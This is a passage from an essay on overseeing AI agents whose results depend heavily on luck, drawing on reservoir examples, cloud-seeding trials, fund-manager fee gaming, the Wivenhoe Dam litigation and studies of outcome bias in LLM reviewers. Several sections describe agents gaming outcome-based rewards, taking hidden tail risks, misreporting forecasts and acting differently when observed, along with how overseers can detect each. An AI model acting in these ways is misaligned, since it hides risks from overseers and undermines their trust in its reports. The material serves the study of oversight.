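Limiting the size of the gradient may not help either. *∇Mimic* (2026) reports that every run of an earlier gradient-based method failed on a simulated humanoid robot. In three runs with detailed records, a single sample had a gradient between 2 and 18 billion times the median. Scaling down the whole batch to limit that gradient would have shrunk the other samples' gradients to almost nothing. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a survey of such simulators, reports substantial evidence that methods without gradients can do better even where the gradients are correct.

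The policy gradient avoids this problem because it never differentiates through the simulator, but the total rewards it uses still depend on tiny details of the starting state.

### Where to stop assigning credit

Beyond the attribution horizon, storms add noise to an action's credit but no usable information, so the obvious remedy is to stop counting rewards at that horizon. If nights were independent, the reservoir agent would need about 136,000 examples when counting a full year of nightly costs after each action, but only about 7,800 when counting three weeks.

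Developers often use a gradual cutoff called discounting, which multiplies a reward's weight by a factor γ for each step of delay. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, bound how strongly the total reward over *T* steps can depend on the starting state. If small differences grow by at most a factor *K* per step and *c* is the sensitivity of a single reward to the state, the bound is

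*c* × ((γ*K*)^*T* − 1)/(γ*K* − 1)

It grows exponentially with *T* if γ*K* is above 1 and levels off if γ*K* is below 1. Using the average growth rate of Lorenz's system as a rough guide, γ would have to be below 0.40 per time unit for it to level off. A nudge of 0.05 takes 5.8 time units to grow to full size, and with γ that low, a reward that far away would count for less than half a percent of an immediate reward.

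Rudd-Jones and colleagues prefer to have the agent learn the whole distribution of possible total rewards instead of only the average. They cite earlier work in which this approach improved the control of stratospheric balloons, which steer by changing altitude to catch different winds. Their proof that the distribution changes smoothly with the starting state requires some randomness or imperfect observation, which most real systems have.

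Any cutoff has a drawback, because some effects of an action last longer than its effect on the weather. In the reservoir example, released water is worth 10 units. Suppose the town doesn't miss it until summer, months later. An agent whose credit stops after three weeks never learns of this loss. It learns that releasing saves 80 units if a storm comes and loses nothing otherwise, so it releases on every night with any risk of a storm, when it should release only if the risk is above 12.5%.

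The usual solution is to stop counting rewards at the cutoff but add an estimated value for the state then. For the reservoir, the estimate should depend on quantities that change slowly, such as the amount of stored water, and ignore that day's weather. This removes most of the noise and keeps the slow effect, but any error in the estimate changes what the agent is rewarded for. If the developer values the lost water at 5 units instead of 10, the agent will release water whenever the risk exceeds 5/80, or 6.25%.

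A cutoff can also hide effects that are too small to detect in one action but add up when the agent repeats it. If each release wears away the riverbank slightly, no single release will have a measurable effect, but a thousand might undermine the bank. The overseer has to look for such effects by comparing whole policies over long periods, and should include any effects it finds when estimating value.

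### Superstitions and undue risks

An agent with too few independent outcomes can learn patterns that aren't there. Suppose its inputs include 40 quantities unrelated to storms, such as the day of the week. In a record of 100 nights, about two of them will seem to predict storms at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent's first few Tuesday water releases happen to turn out badly, it may stop releasing water on Tuesdays and never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. An overseer can test for these false patterns by changing only the irrelevant input in a stored situation and checking whether the agent's action changes.

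Rare disasters make the problem more dangerous. Suppose a reckless way of running the gates saves 1 unit a night but has a 1% chance each night of a disaster that loses 1,000 units. It loses 9 units a night on average, but there is a 37% chance that 100 nights will pass without a disaster. If a developer trains ten careful agents and ten reckless ones on separate sets of 100 nights and keeps the one with the best result, that agent will be reckless 99% of the time. This falls to 37% if all 20 agents face the same weather and the weather alone determines when disasters happen.

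In a simulator, the developer can make a rare disaster more frequent. They could simulate it on half of all nights instead of 1%, count each of those nights at a fiftieth of its normal weight, and count ordinary nights about double. If the true probability is about 1%, the average result stays the same, and the agent meets the disaster often enough to learn from it.

The training method can also make an agent overconfident. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast chance events with known probabilities. With GRPO, the forecasts went to the lowest available value when the true probability was below 50% and to the highest when it was above. The average gap between forecast and observed frequency was 24 percentage points. When they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the gap was 0.2 points. A language model trained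 on the results of real biological experiments showed the same pattern, with a gap of 29 points with the division and 4 without it.

The division causes this by giving less weight to outcomes on which the forecasts' scores differ more. With forecasts near 20%, the scores vary about four times as much on stormy nights as on dry ones, so the division cuts a storm's weight relative to a dry night by three quarters. According to a formula in *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training would then pull the forecast from 20% towards about 6%. The reservoir agent's forecast would fall below its 12.5% threshold, and the agent would hold water back when it should release it.

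Ye and colleagues left out the division when they trained a language-model agent to research and forecast real events. The agent's Brier score, summed over all possible answers, improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on events it had not trained on. All attempts in a group forecast the same event, so they shared its outcome and no simulator was needed. The agent forecast each event on several dates beforehand, but Ye and colleagues scored each date separately. They did not credit early research for later forecasts, which they left to future work.

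## Field trials when no simulator can be trusted

Most ways of separating skill from luck need a simulator or trustworthy odds. An overseer who has neither can experiment on the real system. Each evening the overseer randomly assigns control of the gates to the agent or a reference policy, and after enough evenings compares their average costs. The same random assignment can help discourage the agent from misreporting its forecasts.

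The random draw matters because agents choose their actions for a reason. A good agent releases water when a storm looks likely, so its release nights are stormier than its other nights, and a direct comparison would make releasing look harmful. A coin toss is unrelated to the weather, and over many nights it evens out all other differences between the two groups, including those the overseer never thought to measure. A fixed timetable is simpler but riskier. If the agent runs the gates on weekdays and the usual operator runs them at weekends, the comparison also includes any difference between weekday and weekend water use.

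### How many nights a trial needs

Suppose the overseer tests releasing against holding on nights with a 20% storm risk. Costs have a standard deviation of 8 units after a release and 40 after holding. With *n* independent nights in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE = √((8² + 40²)/*n*)

A result is significant at the 5% level if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 SE. Luck moves the measured difference around the true one, δ, and in 80% of trials it comes out above δ − 0.84 SE. For an 80% chance of a significant result, known as 80% power, δ − 0.84 SE must be at least 1.96 SE, so δ must be at least 2.8 SE. Solving for *n* gives

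*n* = 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ²

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. Releasing is better by 6 units on average, so *n* = 7.85 × 1,664/36, or about 360 nights in each group. That is roughly twice the number at which the expected difference reaches two standard errors.

If such nights come 60 times a year, the trial takes 12 years. The overseer could shorten it by holding more often than releasing, because losses vary more when it holds. The most efficient split, about 84 releases and 419 holds, cuts the trial from about 725 nights to about 500. But holding is the worse choice, so the shorter trial loses about 2,500 units through holding, compared with 2,200 for the longer one.

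Seeing the results of both holding and releasing for the same storm would help more. Holding costs 10 less than releasing on a dry night and 70 more on a stormy one, so the difference has a standard deviation of 32, and about 220 pairs would be enough. This is rarely possible in the field, because each night happens only once. The nearest substitute is two similar reservoirs under the same storm, with one chosen at random to release. If the correlation between their costs is 0.5 instead of 1, the trial needs about 290 pairs.

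### Noise from the agent itself

Language-model agents add further randomness because their behavior varies between attempts. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests of the solutions. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that connect a model to its tools) and two settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times.

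The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Most papers report a single run, so an apparent gain of two or three points may be luck, like the differences between seeds in trading agents. The variation remained even when the model was set to always pick the most likely word, because of effects such as rounding and how servers group requests.

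Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one example, two runs were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in one file and failed to fix the problem, while the second searched the whole folder and succeeded.

The sample-size formula also applies here. With the median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an evaluator needs 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Although an evening on a river can't be repeated the way a software task can, the overseer can get part of the benefit of repetition by giving the agent the stored measurements from one evening many times and counting how often it decides to release. One agent in the study solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt but only 15.5% on all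 five attempts, so a single good decision is weak evidence of what an agent would do on an identical evening.

### Cloud seeding in Wyoming

People have been trying to change the weather since the 1940s, without being able to see what would have happened if they hadn't. Cloud seeding adds tiny particles, usually silver iodide, to clouds that contain liquid water below its freezing point. Ice crystals form on the particles, grow, and fall as snow or rain. Nine US states had active programmes in 2024, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024).

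Wyoming ran a randomised cloud-seeding trial over two mountain ranges from 2008 to 2013, using silver iodide generators on the ground. The planners expected 65 to 70 four-hour experiments a season. There were enough suitable clouds for only about 25 to 30, as SweetwaterNOW's *UW Scientists Contribute to Cloud Seeding Research* reports, and the state legislature extended the funding twice.

After 118 cases, seeding appeared to increase precipitation by about 3%. *Evaluation of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Project (WWMPP) using two approaches* (2018) gives a p-value of 0.28, which means that if seeding did nothing, chance would produce a result at least this strong 28% of the time. The trial therefore left open whether seeding works. If the p-value is two-sided, the standard error was about 2.8 percentage points. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 3% effect would then have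 needed about 800 cases, or nearly 30 seasons at Wyoming's pace.

The evaluation also used an ensemble of simulations with and without seeding, which gave an average increase of 5%, with the middle half of the estimates between 3% and 7%. This estimate is more precise, but it depends on the model representing seeding correctly. The 5% also applies only to suitable clouds, which supply about 30% of the ranges' yearly precipitation, so the gain over a whole year would be about 1.5%.

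GAO calls the benefits of cloud seeding "unproven". The studies it reviewed estimated that seeding increased precipitation by 0 to 20%, but a central difficulty is that nobody knows how much would have fallen anyway. GAO also describes an incentive problem that overseers of AI agents would recognize. Some contracts measure only the number of seeding operations, and operators who evaluate their own work may want a good result to keep the contract.

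States are nevertheless spending millions of dollars on cloud seeding, encouraged by drought and newer data, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *As the West dries up, more companies are promising they can make it rain* (2026). Some of the newer evidence doesn't depend on averaging many storms.

### Acting in a pattern that nature would not produce

In the 2017 SNOWIE experiment in Idaho, an aircraft flew back and forth across the wind while releasing silver iodide. According to *A Transformational Approach to Winter Orographic Weather Modification Research* (2019), the researchers expected the wind to spread the silver iodide into zigzag lines, and radar showed zigzags downwind in several cases. Ordinary snowfall is very unlikely to form a zigzag that matches an aircraft's route, so even a few cases were convincing.

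French, Friedrich and colleagues (2018), in *Precipitation formation from orographic cloud seeding*, used radar and aircraft instruments to follow the ice crystals from their formation to the mountain surface, a process nobody had directly observed in full before. They note that these data alone do not settle whether seeding is effective.

*Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding* (Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 100, 196 and 275 acre-feet of water fell from the lines on three days (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). Spread over the landscape, this was very little. Gauges recorded between 0.05 and 0.3 millimetres as the lines passed, with an uncertainty of 0.1 millimetres. On one day, one of two gauges at the same site showed an increase in snowfall and the other did not.

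Those three days were unusual. Zaremba, Rauber and colleagues (2024), in *On the Radar Detection of Cloud Seeding Effects in Wintertime Orographic Cloud Systems*, report that only 3 of SNOWIE's 18 seeding periods produced a clear signature, all of them when natural snowfall was weak. They calculate that seeding must strengthen the radar echo by about 5 decibels, or roughly threefold, to stand out from natural variation. In the other 15 periods, seeding may have had no effect or one that the radar couldn't show, so the three clear cases can't be used to estimate an average for all 18. The method also wouldn't have helped in Wyoming, because ground generators that run continuously leave no lines to look for.

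Rainmaker, a company founded in 2023, uses a similar method with drones that fly distinctive patterns. KSL's *Rainmaker touts proof that cloud seeding delivers results* reports the company's claims of 82 unambiguous seeding signatures by April and 143 million gallons of extra water in Utah and Oregon. That volume is about 440 acre-feet, less than the combined estimate for SNOWIE's three days, although Rainmaker believes its true total was much larger.

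Rainmaker's *Validation Report* (2026) describes how the company estimates an amount of water from radar images. In August 2026 its drones flew seven missions in about three hours over the Kenai Peninsula in Alaska. After each one, the analysts used the wind to work out where an effect should appear and looked there for a new echo. They checked that the echo moved and grew as seeded snow should, and that similar echoes followed the other missions. They identified one such echo per mission, outlined each by hand, and converted the echoes to amounts of water using 27 variants of a standard formula. The average estimate was 57.6 acre-feet.

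Natural precipitation was falling at the same time, and Rainmaker accounted for what would have fallen without seeding only by subtracting a constant 5 decibels from the radar readings. The published range of about 42 to 89 acre-feet reflects only the choice of formula, and Rainmaker acknowledges that the range leaves out other errors, such as those in the hand-drawn outlines.

Sham missions would strengthen the evidence. The drones would fly every pattern, but a random draw would decide which flights released silver iodide, and the analysts would mark signatures without knowing which flights those were. If they found signatures after the real releases but rarely after the sham ones, wishful thinking would be a poor explanation.

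Even then, a visible local effect does not establish the total benefit, which also depends on how often suitable clouds come and on what happens elsewhere. According to GAO, some studies suggest that seeding slightly increases precipitation outside the target area, while others suggest a slight decrease. Estimates for a whole river basin can come from simulations, but relying on them again requires trusting a simulator. For example, *Simulated Hydrologic Impacts of Cloud Seeding in the North Platte* (2026) calculates 6,921 acre-feet of extra streamflow in one year.

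### Building a comparison from untreated places

Most seeding programmes don't randomise. *Bias-Adjusted Attribution Estimation for Rainfall Enhancement Trials* (2026) treats even field trials of rain enhancement as closer to observational studies, because researchers can't fully control conditions outdoors. Synthetic control can estimate a total effect from such data by comparing the treated place with a weighted combination of untreated places. Researchers choose the weights so that the two match before treatment starts, and any later gap between them is the estimated effect.

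Suppose that, before cloud seeding began in valley A, its snowfall closely matched 60% of valley B's plus 40% of valley C's. In the first seeded winter, B gets 500 millimetres and C gets 300, so the twin built from that weighted sum predicts 0.6 × 500 + 0.4 × 300 = 420 millimetres for A. A gets 441, which is 5% more. If the twin's predictions are typically off by 10%, a 5% gap is unremarkable, and the study would need about 31 independent seeded winters for 80% power to detect an effect of that size. Analysts can also repeat the calculation for valleys that nobody seeded. If 5% gaps are common there, the gap in A is weak evidence that seeding worked.

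*Using Synthetic Control to Assess the Climatological Significance of Cloud Seeding* (Lamb and Donohue, 2026) applies the method to 832 recorded periods of seeding in the United States between 2000 and 2025. Lamb and Donohue used a language model to extract dates, places and other details from reports that operators must file with NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. The extraction was about 98% accurate on 200 records that they also labelled by hand. Their conference abstract describes the analysis but gives no estimate of the effect, so it isn't yet evidence for or against seeding.

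Extracting data accurately from a report doesn't correct errors in the report itself. GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) estimates that more than half of the reports filed with NOAA contain errors, including missing information such as maps. If a report gives the wrong area, the analysis may count an unseeded valley as seeded, which tends to hide a real effect.

The timing of a programme can make seeding look more effective than it is. Communities often start seeding after a drought, and a very dry winter is usually followed by a less dry one whether anyone seeds or not. Comparison with an untreated twin that had the same drought and recovery corrects for this, but if the twin is poorly matched, the recovery can be mistaken for a result of seeding. One of GAO's interviewees pointed out that untreated places are also becoming harder to find as seeding spreads.

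Synthetic control suits a single permanent change, such as giving an agent control of all the gates on one river at once. The overseer would compare that river with a combination of rivers the agent doesn't manage. Good comparisons are harder to find in markets, because a large trader's orders may move the prices of every similar asset.

### Random holdouts for an agent

Where the overseer can randomise, the simplest design is a holdout, which leaves a random share of decisions to the reference policy. The agent should commit to its choice before the draw, so that it can't behave differently when it knows its choice will be carried out.

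Recording both choices also greatly shortens the trial. On nights when the agent and the reference policy would do the same thing, the draw changes nothing. Suppose they differ on one night in ten, and the better choice on those nights is worth 6 units more. Averaged over all nights, the difference is only 0.6, and with the same standard deviations as before, the overseer would need about 73,000 nights to detect it. If the overseer draws only on nights when the choices differ, it would need about 725 of them, which would take about 7,300 nights, or 20 years, at one reservoir. The overseer would therefore have to pool results from many reservoirs. Neighbouring reservoirs share storms, so 50 of them provide much less information than 50 independent ones. Drawing separately for each reservoir helps, because some will release water and others will hold it during the same storm.

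Testing with a random pattern of releases takes far fewer nights, but it can show only that the water reaches a gauge downstream, not that the agent's releases prevent floods. Suppose the agent makes small, harmless releases on five of ten nights, chosen at random. There are 252 possible schedules. If the releases had no effect on the gauge, the probability that its readings would match the real schedule better than any of the other 251 would be 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. The overseer could repeat the test at gauges farther away, with the expected delay fixed in advance, to measure without a simulator how far the effect of a release can be traced.

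Such effects are easier to see in quiet conditions. *Repurposing weather modification for cloud research showcased by ice crystal growth* describes how the CLOUDLAB project in Switzerland systematically varies its seeding experiments on winter cloud layers that stay nearly unchanged for long periods. An overseer could likewise test small releases when the river is steady. But a release may work differently in a flood, when it matters most, so the results might not carry over.

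### When one trial affects the next

The effects of a release can last into the following night, when the draw may select a different policy. Suppose releasing every night would save 6 units a night compared with holding every night. Of these, 4 come from that night's release and 2 from the extra room that the previous night's release left in the reservoir. How much of this saving the trial measures depends on the schedule.

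| Schedule | Estimated saving per night |
|---|---|
| Release and hold on alternate nights | 2 |
| A new draw every night | 4 |
| A new draw every week | 5.7 |
| A new draw every week, ignoring each week's first night | 6 |

Strict alternation does worst because every night of holding follows a release and benefits from the extra room. If each night is assigned at random, half the nights in each group follow a release, so the benefit from the night before cancels out and the trial doesn't measure it. Longer blocks measure more of this benefit but allow fewer independent comparisons.

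Each block should therefore last a few times longer than the effect that carries over. For stored water, that could mean months. The overseer can avoid such long blocks by starting each one with the same amount of water in the reservoir, or by adding the value of the water left at the end of each block to that block's result.

Changes in distant weather are less of a problem, because beyond the attribution horizon a release adds noise to the comparison without biasing it.

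### When randomising is too dangerous

The overseer has to stop the random draw when holding back water might burst the dam. Cloud-seeding programmes face a similar risk, and US states commonly require them to have rules for stopping when, for example, the snowpack is already deep or forecasters expect flooding. The overseer of a reservoir could also write down in advance when to stop the draw and take the safest available action.

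Smaller variations may still be acceptable on some of those nights. The draw could decide whether the agent releases slightly more or slightly less than planned, within limits that engineers consider safe. This would show the effect of a small adjustment, but detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many nights. The overseer also can't assume that a large change would have a proportionally larger effect.

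A successful trial is only weak evidence that an agent won't cause a very rare disaster. If the agent makes 360 independent decisions without a dam failure, the probability of failure per decision could still be as high as 0.8%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a probability above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 independent decisions without a failure.

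## Judging the decision when the record cannot settle it

An agent can get through hundreds of nights of a field trial safely and still cause a disaster later. Investors have the same problem with fund managers. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proves that managers with no special knowledge can profit from any pay scheme that aims to reward superior returns, and can collect a sizable share of the fees intended for skilled managers.

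### Five perfect years without skill

Suppose that each year a fund grows by 10% with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%, and otherwise loses everything. Its average growth factor is 1.1 × 1/1.1 = 1, so investors gain nothing on average. But the chance of five good years in a row is (1/1.1)⁵, or 62%. During those years, the fund's record is identical to that of a manager who can earn 10% every year.

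*The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* (Noe and Young, 2012) shows how to build a similar fund from ordinary financial contracts. Its fictional trader, McCoy, holds $500 million in shares that track the S&P 500. Once a year, McCoy sells options that give the buyers all the fund's shares if the index falls below a certain level by the end of the month. Market prices imply that the chance of this is about 1 in 20, so the options bring in about 5% of the fund's value, which McCoy spends on more shares. In 19 years out of 20, the fund beats the index by 5% and McCoy receives a fifth of that gain, about $5 million, as a bonus, but in the other year the fund loses everything.

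Telling a skilled fund manager from an imitator by returns alone can take decades. An investor who starts out thinking the two are equally likely needs about 31 straight years of 10% growth to be 95% sure the manager is skilled. Noe and Young calculate 38 years for a fund that beats the market by 8%. Even these figures assume that a skilled manager never has a bad year.

### Why paying later does not help

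A bank could hold back McCoy's bonus for five years and pay it only if the fund survives, which happens 77% of the time. The fund's lead over the index would by then have compounded to 28%, so the bonus would be about 5.5% of the fund's starting value. Allowing for the chance that the fund fails, that is worth 4.3% on average, the same as paying a 1% bonus after each good year over the five years. The delay therefore leaves McCoy's expected pay almost unchanged, though the money arrives later.

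A clawback, which lets the bank recover past bonuses after a loss, has the same weakness. With a five-year clawback, McCoy still keeps everything 77% of the time. Foster and Young found that unskilled managers still earn a substantial share of the fees under postponed pay, clawbacks and even outright penalties.

The result assumes that pay depends only on returns and that managers have limited liability, so they can lose little more than their jobs and bonuses in a disaster. Noe and Young conclude that only severe personal penalties would work. Such penalties could also drive away skilled managers, whose investments sometimes fail too. Foster and Young point out that some performance measures, unlike pay schemes, can't be manipulated. But a test that always passes the skilled manager after five years of 10% growth must also pass the imitator 62% of the time, because the imitator's record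 is identical that often.

An overseer who can see the fund's positions will see the options as soon as McCoy sells them, and can tell from their price that the extra 5% is only fair payment for the risk. A Project Syndicate column on hedge funds recommends that managers tell investors how much they could lose. *Delegated portfolio management* warns that continuous monitoring is expensive and that most managers resist it. Funds that disclose their holdings only on set dates can also change them just beforehand to make them look better. Noe and Young add that many more normal-looking strategies, such as large currency bets made with borrowed money, carry the same hidden risk. An overseer who can see from the positions what could go wrong still needs to know how likely it is.

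### The same risk without any intent

McCoy takes the risk on purpose, but a manager who honestly overestimates their own ability can do the same harm. Project Syndicate gives the example of a manager who sells insurance against a market crash and sincerely believes a crash is much less likely than market prices imply.

Training can produce this behaviour in an agent that has no beliefs about its own skill. In the earlier example of reckless gate control, choosing the best of 20 agents after 100 nights nearly always selected a reckless one. *The fair reward problem* (2019) describes a similar effect in automated trading, where firms that search past data can always find a strategy with a superior record, which then does worse in real trading. These cases suggest that trained agents will pick up hidden risks, an inference that assumes only that the reward depends on results and that disasters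 are rare.

A developer can make the training penalty for a disaster as large as they like, so limited liability is not the obstacle here. But the penalty has no effect unless the disaster happens during training.

Noe and Young use an example to show why rewarding an absence of disasters works so poorly. A bank's risk manager can prevent a 1% chance of collapse by working carefully, but would need £10,000 to make the effort worthwhile. If the bank can reward only survival, it has to offer at least £1 million, because a careless manager would still collect the reward 99% of the time. An inventor whose £10,000 of effort raises the chance of success from zero to 1% would also need a £1 million prize, but the firm would pay it only one time in a hundred, at an average cost of £10,000. An agent that guards against floods is in the risk manager's position, and a night without a flood is very weak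 evidence that it was careful.

### How to review a decision

The alternative is to judge the decision by what the agent could have known. The procedure below is a proposal for overseeing agents, not an established method. It combines ideas from decision analysis and forecasting.

1. Fix what was knowable. Collect the measurements and forecasts available when the agent acted, and remove everything that arrived later.
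2. List the options, including any that the agent didn't consider.
3. Compare their expected results, using an archived ensemble for the odds and including rare losses.
4. Ask the reviewers for a written verdict before telling them what happened.
5. Choose the cases by a random draw, so that reviewers examine successes as well as failures.

The second step can change the verdict. With a 20% chance of a storm, the average loss is 14 units from releasing and 20 from holding, so releasing is the better of those two. But if a forecast as good as the best one in the earlier example was due at midnight, and a release then would have worked just as well, the average loss from waiting was 9.2 units, and releasing at once was a mistake.

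The random draw in the fifth step helps catch hidden risks early. Suppose a reckless policy has a 1% chance of disaster each night, and reviewers recognise it on any night they review. An overseer who reviews only disasters discovers the problem after the first one, but one who also reviews a random 5% of nights discovers it before any disaster about 83% of the time. Reviewing only failures would also reveal the outcome to the reviewers and reward constant alarms, as in the forecaster's dilemma.

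Research on coding agents gives another reason to look at successes. *AgentLens* (2026) scores how an agent worked as well as whether its code passed the tests. It identifies "Lucky Passes", where the agent succeeded despite a poor process, and failures where the agent stayed close to a known good process. In both cases, the test result alone would be a misleading measure of how well the agent worked.

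### What knowing the outcome does to reviewers

The fourth step guards against outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision higher when it turns out well. Baron and Hershey found this bias in five studies of medical decisions and monetary gambles. In the first, 20 people each rated 15 medical decisions, some of which differed only in who made the decision or how it turned out. Across the studies, participants rated decision makers' thinking and competence higher after good outcomes, even though they knew everything relevant that the decision makers knew. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings said no, but still gave higher ratings after good outcomes.

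*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first study with 692 people. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare the two, but the outcome still affected the ratings.

*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a case that shows how strongly an outcome can affect ratings of a decision. A physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70. In one version, the operation has an 8% death rate and succeeds. In the other, it has a 2% death rate and the patient dies. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave the decision an average rating of 1.66 in the first version and 0.88 in the second, even though the lower death rate made the second decision the better one.

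### Language models as reviewers

Overseers increasingly use language models to review agents' work, but few studies have directly tested these models for outcome bias. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a 2024 study of judgments about legal responsibility in which hindsight affected language models much more than people.

Nakayashiki's own experiment tested whether chance affects the lessons that models write for later use. It used 256 invented tasks, each with a choice between two tools. A log showed that one tool had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and the other in 50–70%. In the key condition, the previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool after seeing the log, the previous result and the lesson.

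Averaged over 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. Some of this may be sensible caution, because a recent failure could mean that the tool is broken. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log had no information about whether failures were independent, and still about 4 points when it included a statement that they were. Six models showed a clear effect, while in the other five it was under 10 points and may have been close to zero. Lessons from a lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect.

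Telling the models to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate of bad choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. A neutral instruction that allowed them to answer that no change was needed lowered it to 3.1%. An overseer who has a model write lessons after each flood should therefore let it conclude that the agent did nothing wrong.

Other evidence suggests that overseers should hide the outcome instead of asking a model to ignore it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that showing models an earlier score shifted their own ratings. An explicit warning didn't reduce the shift, though it was tested with only one combination of model and task. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for five weighted estimates instead of one. Across 45 registered tests covering several biases, the only effect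 larger than the minimum set in advance was an increase in error. Asking a model what influenced it is also unreliable. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that models rarely acknowledge the cues that change their verdicts.

An overseer can test a model reviewer for outcome bias by giving separate copies the same decision, half with a good outcome and half with a bad one. If the ratings differ, the model has the bias. Leaving out the outcome may not prevent the bias when the event is famous, because the model may have learned the outcome in training.

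### The Wivenhoe Dam flood

In January 2011 the Brisbane River flooded homes and businesses in Queensland, Australia. Wivenhoe Dam, upstream, stores drinking water and holds back floods. Four engineers controlled releases from it and the nearby Somerset Dam. About 6,870 people and businesses later joined a lawsuit that blamed the engineers' decisions. The Supreme Court of New South Wales' trial judgment, *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), reconstructs what the engineers knew each day.

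By early January the ground was saturated and both dams were above their normal full level, but the engineers stopped flood releases on 2 January. Forecasts of significant rain began the next day and grew steadily worse. The engineers did not resume releases until the afternoon of 7 January, and for the next three days they kept releases low enough to leave the remaining low-lying bridges open. From 9 to 11 January, 350 to 400 millimetres of rain fell above the dams.

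On 11 January the lake rose past 74 metres, the level at which protecting the dam takes priority, and the engineers had to open the gates much further. Homes and businesses start to flood when the river's flow reaches 4,000 cubic metres per second. At Moggill, a Brisbane suburb, it peaked at more than 10,400, of which the dam supplied between 4,200 and 5,300.

The engineers had based their releases on "rain on the ground", meaning rain that had already fallen, and planned only 12 to 15 hours ahead. They said they had used forecasts for "situational awareness", but the judge found that they had effectively ignored them. The dams' operating manual mentions rainfall forecasts 12 times, and the judge read it as requiring the engineers to use them to predict the level of the lake. The manual also ranked protecting the city above keeping rural bridges open.

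More rain fell than the forecasts had predicted, so hindsight was a particular danger. The judge acknowledged this and relied on what the forecasts had shown at the time, which was a strong likelihood of very heavy rain and a reasonable possibility of as much as actually fell. The judge also distinguished honest mistakes under pressure from the engineers' failure to follow a manual they had helped to write.

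The claimants' expert, Ronald Christensen, simulated ten alternative ways of running the dams to establish what the engineers should have done. The defendants accused him of using hindsight to design the simulations, and their lawyers cross-examined him for 22 days. The judge initially shared their suspicion but gradually dropped it. The claimants had to show that a competent engineer *would* have followed one of the simulations, not just that one *could* have. By that standard, an engineer could reasonably distrust the eight-day forecast but had to use the four-day one.

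The judge accepted three of the ten simulations. One started on 2 January and two started at midnight on 8 January, with the lake as the engineers had actually left it. An overseer reviewing a series of decisions likewise needs to judge each one from the situation the agent faced, even if the agent's own earlier mistakes created that situation.

### Why the appeal came out differently

In 2021 the Court of Appeal reversed the finding against Seqwater, the dams' owner. The other two defendants had already agreed to settle. The appeal judges considered the same flood and the same decisions but disagreed with the trial judge on two main points.

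First, according to Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021), the appeal court applied a more lenient standard than the trial judge, who had applied the ordinary standard of reasonable care. Under the appeal court's standard, which is for public authorities, Seqwater was liable only if no such authority could properly have considered the engineers' conduct reasonable. It helped Seqwater that several trained and experienced engineers had agreed on each step.

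The second was how to predict the level of the lake. The trial judge had read the manual as requiring a prediction that assumed no further releases. According to a summary by Maurice Blackburn, the claimants' law firm, the appeal court rejected this reading because it would push engineers to prioritize protecting the city even when it was in no danger. The court also rejected Seqwater's ground of appeal about weather forecasts, so the reversal did not depend on that argument.

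An overseer should decide in advance whether, to pass, an agent must do what a competent operator would do or only choose within a reasonable range. Suppose experts put tonight's storm risk between 10% and 20%, and holding water back is the better choice at 10% but not at 20%. An agent that holds water back fails the first test if the overseer settles on 20%, but could pass the second. The overseer also has to state what the predictions assume about the agent's later actions.

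Agreement among reviewers or operators deserves less weight when they are all copies of one model. The copies are likely to share blind spots, so their agreement adds little to a single copy's opinion.

### When the agent knows more than its reviewers

Reviewers may mark down a good decision because they don't understand it. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found this in models that judged whether other agents had completed tasks on a phone. The judges missed some real successes because of an "unfamiliar success state", where they applied stricter criteria than the test itself. This problem could be worse for more capable agents, since more of their good decisions would look strange to reviewers.

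At the reservoir, the overseer can use weather records to test such a disagreement. Suppose the agent holds water back because it puts the storm risk at 5%, while the reviewers, relying on the official forecast, put it at 20%. The reviewers should record the disagreement without marking the decision as wrong. Over 50 independent nights with the same disagreement, the chance of seeing five or fewer storms is 96% if the agent's estimate is right and 5% if the official forecast is right.

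This works only if the agent states its odds and the same kind of disagreement comes up often. If the dispute is about a new way of running the gates, the overseer needs a simulator or a field trial. If a mistake could burst the dam, the overseer can reasonably refuse a strategy that nobody understands, even if that means rejecting some good ones.

### When the agent's reasons are untrue

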